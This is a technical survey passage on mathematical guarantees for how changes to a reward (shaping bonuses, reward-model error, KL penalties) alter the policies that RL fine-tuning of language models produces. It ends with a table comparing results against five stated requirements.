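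Such a theorem would have to meet five requirements. It should measure the change in reward with a quantity the developer can compute. It should hold for neural networks, where the same parameters serve every prompt. It should describe the algorithm that developers actually run, including sampling, clipping and normalisation. Its constants should be small enough that the bound excludes some outcomes at practical settings. It should also limit changes in behaviour that the reward does not score.

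### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly. The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that cannot cause this problem, now known as potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this result and its later extensions.

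The developer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state a number. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. These terms cancel, so after T steps the discounted total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the same policies remain optimal.

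Developers usually train language models with γ = 1 on responses that end. The proof then holds only if all finished responses have the same potential, normally zero. Suppose the potential is a score for how promising a partial solution looks, and the prompt alone scores 0.3. One response passes through scores of 0.5 and 0.8 before it ends, so its extra rewards are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.8. Another passes through 0.5 and 0.1 and earns +0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. Both total −0.3. Without the final drop to zero, the totals would be +0.5 and −0.2, and the model would earn extra reward for responses that look promising just before they end.

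The guarantee holds for potentials of any size, even those large enough to make the two reward functions very far apart by Xu's measure. The optimum under a KL penalty also stays the same, because the potential changes every response's total reward by the same constant.

However, most bonuses that developers add do not have this form. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for finished answers in JSON gives some finished responses a higher potential than others. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions, any extra reward for steps that lacks the potential-based form can change the best policy in some environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the developer needs another argument to show it.

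Shaping also preserves ties. It lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the gaps between actions stay the same. A million equally good responses remain equally good, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training will favour. In practice, the effect depends on how the algorithm uses the extra reward. If GRPO adds up each response's rewards before comparing responses, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every total and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the algorithm credits individual tokens, training may take a different path and end at a different optimum. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked, though in the idealised theory it should make no difference.

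Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training. A step from s to s′ at time k adds γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s) to the reward, and the terms cancel as before, provided that each state has the same potential on departure as it had on arrival. This proves that the best policy stays the same, but it gives no limit on how fast the potential may change before learning becomes unstable. Bahrpeyma found no general rule for this in the literature, so researchers choose update rates and stopping points by experiment.

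These theorems don't cover RLHF with a retrained reward model. Bahrpeyma classifies it as reward replacement, because it leaves no separate task reward whose best policy the theorems could preserve. Such guarantees also need careful checking. The review reports that a 2015 shaping method was falsely claimed to preserve the best policy, and that other researchers adopted it before the claim was corrected.

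### The range of rewards that keeps a policy optimal

Sensitivity analysis, a standard tool of linear programming, asks how far the numbers in a problem can change before the best solution changes. It applies to Markov decision processes because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when no single action improves on it:

R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) for every state s and action a,

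where V is the value under π. Both sides are linear in the reward. If the developer moves the reward in a fixed direction, from R to R + tD, each inequality therefore gives a limit on t. The policy stays optimal over the interval that satisfies all of them.

This interval is often wider than the action-gap result suggests, because that result covers changes in every direction. For the model that is right 80% of the time in prose and 78% in JSON, if the reward arrives only at the end, the action-gap result guarantees that prose stays optimal under any change smaller than 0.01. If the only change is a bonus for JSON, prose stays optimal for bonuses up to 0.02, and it stays optimal under any penalty for JSON. Similarly, in the earlier example of thorough, balanced and terse policies, the balanced policy is optimal for every length weight between 0.25 and about 0.67.

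If a policy is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for every weighted average of them, because it scores at least as well as any other policy on both. A developer who shows that a policy is optimal at weights of 0.3 and 0.6 therefore doesn't need to check the weights in between.

For language models, there are too many inequalities to check, one for each possible next token after each possible prefix. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prefixes. A developer can compare a few policies, as in the examples, but can't rule out every alternative.

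*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) offers a more local guarantee by proving that a small change in the optimal values can alter the best action only in states where the action gap is small. A tie in one state therefore doesn't make the policy unstable everywhere. In code, for example, the choice of a closing bracket may be stable even if the choice of a variable name is not. But when the reward scores only the final answer, nearly all tokens may tie in most states, in which case the guarantee covers few states.

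Reisinger and Zhang proved a mathematical connection between randomisation and stability in *Regularity and Stability of Feedback Relaxed Controls* (2021), four years before Xu. They studied continuous-time control of a system subject to random disturbances, with a bonus for randomised actions similar to an entropy bonus. With this bonus, the value and the optimal control each change by at most a constant times the change in the problem's parameters, which include the reward. They also derived an equation for the rate of change. Xu's entropy bound is a counterpart for discrete time steps. Neither result covers a neural network trained for a limited time.

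### Stability when a prompt changes

"Stability" has another meaning in learning theory, and a guarantee of that kind is easily mistaken for an answer to Xu's question. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) call a training method stable if replacing one prompt in the training set hardly changes the resulting policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, even on the prompt where the difference is largest.

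The main theorem shows that the policy that is optimal on n training prompts falls short of the best possible policy by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. It assumes that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and response, and that the policy has the matching exponential form. It also assumes that the true reward is available during training and that the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which features can vary, with a remainder that shrinks like 1/n.

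These assumptions remove some of the main difficulties of real training. The policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, as a neural network does, but some setting of those weights is exactly right for every prompt, so improving the policy on one prompt never requires making it worse on another. Li and colleagues warn that human preferences may not be linear, and that people who rely on the bounds in safety-critical uses could underestimate errors.

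The constants are also large. If the feature vectors and the true weights have length at most 1 and the KL coefficient is 1, one term of the bound at 95% confidence is 18·√(3.7/n). Reducing this term to 0.1, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, takes about 120,000 prompts. The theorem for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step, needs n⁴ steps to match the 1/√n rate, or 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts. This theorem also applies to the step with the smallest overall gradient, whereas developers normally use the last step or the one that scores best on a test. Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 feature dimensions, not on a language model.

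Training on more prompts doesn't reduce the effect of a change in the reward. Replacing one prompt in 10,000 affects one ten-thousandth of the training objective, but a bonus for JSON affects every prompt on which the model might use JSON. With more data, the policy gets closer to the optimum for whatever reward the developer chose, even if that reward is wrong.

Longer training can affect the two kinds of stability in opposite ways. In Li and colleagues' theorem for gradient ascent, the bound on the effect of replacing a prompt shrinks as training continues, but in the earlier example of two responses under plain policy gradient, longer training made the policy more sensitive to a reward difference.

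### From reward error to lost reward

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the assumption of linear rewards. They bound the gap between a policy's penalised reward as measured on a sample and its true penalised reward by the sum of three errors.

The first comes from sampling. If the evaluation uses n prompts with K responses each, this error is at most

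(1 + 2βτ) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))]

with probability 1 − δ. Here β is the KL coefficient, and τ is the limit at which the software clips the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. With 10,000 prompts, eight responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.06 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The second error comes from the reward model. It is at most the root-mean-square reward error on the training distribution times √(1 + χ²), the bound derived earlier from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example there, bad responses rose from 0.01% to 10%, which made the multiplier about 10. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 would then give a bound of 1, the entire reward scale.

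Clipping causes the third error, which equals β times the average amount that clipping removes. More data doesn't reduce this error. A low limit τ reduces sampling noise but changes the objective. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for the best limit, which in this example clips about 4% of the log ratios.

The result applies to any policy, including a neural network trained with GRPO, because it assesses the policy after training. It can also cover a choice between checkpoints. If the developer uses the evaluation data to pick one of 100 checkpoints, the sampling error in the example rises only from 0.06 to 0.09. A guarantee that covers every possible setting of a network's parameters is much harder to obtain, because it includes a term for how much the training data determined those parameters. If that term were just one unit per million parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters would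 have a sampling error of about 0.8, even before the multiplier for clipping.

The bound for a single policy meets more of the five needs than most, but it compares two scores for one policy rather than the policies that two rewards would produce. Tang and colleagues point out that developers can't usually measure the reward model's root-mean-square error from preference labels. Labels show which response people prefer, but not the true reward of either.

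Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, do compare two rewards. Let π_r and π_s be the optimal policies for bounded rewards r and s under the same KL penalty, and let r* be the true reward. They prove that

|E[r* under π_r] − E[r* under π_s]| ≤ C · sd(r*) · rms(r − s),

where sd is the standard deviation and rms the root mean square, both measured on responses from the base model. A developer with two candidate reward models could estimate rms(r − s) by scoring the same sample of responses with both.

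The weakness of this guarantee is that C can be very large. In the worst case, it is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest size of either reward. For rewards of size at most 1, that is 7.4 at β = 1, about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1, and a number with 872 digits at β = 0.001. For the JSON bonus of 0.01 at β = 0.1, the guarantee limits the change in average true reward to less than about 20 million, but that change can't exceed 1 anyway. The tanh bound, which uses the largest reward change instead of the average, limits the effect of the same bonus to 0.025.

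A better proof could reduce C, but not remove its exponential growth. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 0.5, and a bad kind of response, with a true reward of 0, makes up 0.67% of the base model's output. A faulty reward model gives the bad kind a score of 1. At β = 0.1, optimising for the faulty reward makes this rare error common. The optimal policy writes bad responses half the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The product of sd(r*) and rms(r − s) is only 0.0034, so C has to be at least 74. With a smaller β and a rarer bad response, C has to be about 0.5 · exp(0.5/β), which has 217 digits at β = 0.001.

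Monteiro Paes and colleagues use their bound to explain why averaging several reward models helps. If the models' errors are independent, the policy trained on the average approaches the policy trained on their expected reward. The gap between the two shrinks like 1/√n for n models, so using 20 models instead of 5 halves it. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

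### Limits on behaviour that the reward does not score

A bound on reward does little to limit changes in style. To limit changes in behaviour that the reward doesn't score, the developer has to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that the policy's gain in reward over the reference model grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence between the two, provided the reference model's rewards don't have heavy tails.

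This bound was meant for rewards, but it also applies to behaviour. If each response scores 1 when it mentions a goblin and 0 otherwise, that score can replace the reward in the bound. The score can't have heavy tails, so the share of responses that mention goblins changes by at most √(KL/2), whatever reward the developer trained on. This holds for any network and any algorithm, and the developer can estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses.

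If two policies are each within a KL divergence of k from the reference model, the rate of any behaviour differs between them by at most √(2k). To guarantee a difference of no more than 10 percentage points, k can be at most 0.005. But then neither policy can be more than 5 points more accurate than the reference model, because the bound limits wanted changes as much as unwanted ones. When k is 0.5 or more, the bound guarantees nothing, and a policy that only gives responses to which the reference model assigns a total probability of 1% has a KL divergence of at least 4.6.

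Monteiro Paes and colleagues have a formula that is more precise, though it applies only to the optimum. Let f be any number that describes a response, and let w = exp(r/β)/Z be the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the response's probability. Then

change in the average of f = covariance of f and w under the base model.

They use it for rewards, but f can again mark whether an answer shows a behaviour. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 10% of its JSON answers and 2% of its prose answers, and uses each format half the time. The overall rate is 6%. A bonus of 0.01 for JSON raises this rate to 6.2% at β = 0.1 and to 10% at β = 0.001. A developer could therefore predict a side effect before training, using only samples from the base model. But the developer has to think of the behaviour first, and the estimates converge slowly when β is small because a few rare responses dominate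 the average.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it would miss side effects on prompts where the reward doesn't apply, such as the spread of OpenAI's goblins. None of these theorems predicts how rewarding a neural network on one prompt changes its behaviour on another.

Real training also falls short of the optimum that the formula describes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. Three common training methods, GRPO, PPO and DPO, ended well below this maximum at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, came very close to it.

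But two policies can earn nearly the same reward when only one of them is stable. Suppose every sampled answer is correct and half are in JSON. With no bonus for JSON, best-of-2 returns JSON half the time. With any bonus, however small, it returns JSON whenever at least one sample is in JSON, which happens 75% of the time. For best-of-16, the share is 99.998%. Best-of-N picks the sample with the highest reward, so its output distribution can jump when a small bonus breaks a tie. The KL-penalised optimum, which best-of-N nearly matches in reward, changes smoothly as the bonus changes.

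### The results against the five needs

The table includes three results from earlier sections: the action-gap result, the tanh bound, and Shang and colleagues' guarantee for reward errors on outputs that the starting model rarely produces.

| Result | What it controls | Measurable reward distance | Neural networks | Algorithm really used | Informative constants | Unscored behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
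| Potential-based shaping | Set of optimal policies | Not needed; the developer checks the form | No | No | Yes, exact | No, if policies tie |
| Action gap and sensitivity range | Optimal policy | Yes for a known bonus, but the gap is hard to measure | No | No | Only in small problems | Yes, within the range |
| Reisinger and Zhang | Value and optimal control | Yes, in their setting | No | No | Not worked out for text | Yes, in their setting |
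| Tanh bound | Optimal policy under a KL penalty | Yes for a known bonus | No | No | At β = 0.1, but not at 0.001 | Yes |
| Shang and colleagues | Trained policy | Partly; needs the probability of rare outputs | No, a simplified model | Partly, exact gradients | Only for short training | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Penalised reward | The reward doesn't change | No, linear features | Partly, plain gradient ascent | No | No |
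| Tang and colleagues | Error in one policy's measured score | Not from preference labels | Yes | Yes, after training | Only near the reward model's data | No |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, error bound | True reward at the optimum | Yes, between two reward models | No | No | Only for β near 1 | No |
| KL limit from Mroueh and Nitsure | Rate of any behaviour | Not used | Yes | Yes | Only at very small KL | Yes |

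No result meets all five needs. The two that cover real networks and algorithms apply only to a policy that already exists, so a developer can't use them to predict what policy the next reward will produce. Rad and colleagues' threshold predicts the direction of GRPO training from a verifier's error rates, but it assumes random errors and a simplified model, and it covers only accuracy.

Xu acknowledges that his theory also implicitly assumes access to every state, whereas a real policy learns only from the states it encounters in training. He expects this difference to matter when the mix of tasks changes. A model trained mostly on programming, for instance, may balance its rewards in a way that doesn't suit other work.

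The distance between two trained policies is at most the sum of three distances: from the first policy to the optimum for its reward, from that optimum to the optimum for the second reward, and from there to the second policy. The tanh bound covers only the middle distance. The earlier formula for the KL-penalised objective bounds the other two, because it implies that a policy whose penalised reward is s below the maximum is within √(s/(2β)) of the optimum in total variation. With β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.002 for each policy, these two distances are at most 0.1 each. For a JSON bonus of 0.01, the total distance is at most 0.225, whatever network or algorithm the developer used.

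With β = 0.001, the same shortfall gives an outer bound of 1, which rules out nothing. A developer can estimate the first policy's shortfall after training by calculating the maximum from samples of the base model. But to know the distance before training on the second reward, the developer would also need a limit on that run's shortfall, which none of these results provides.
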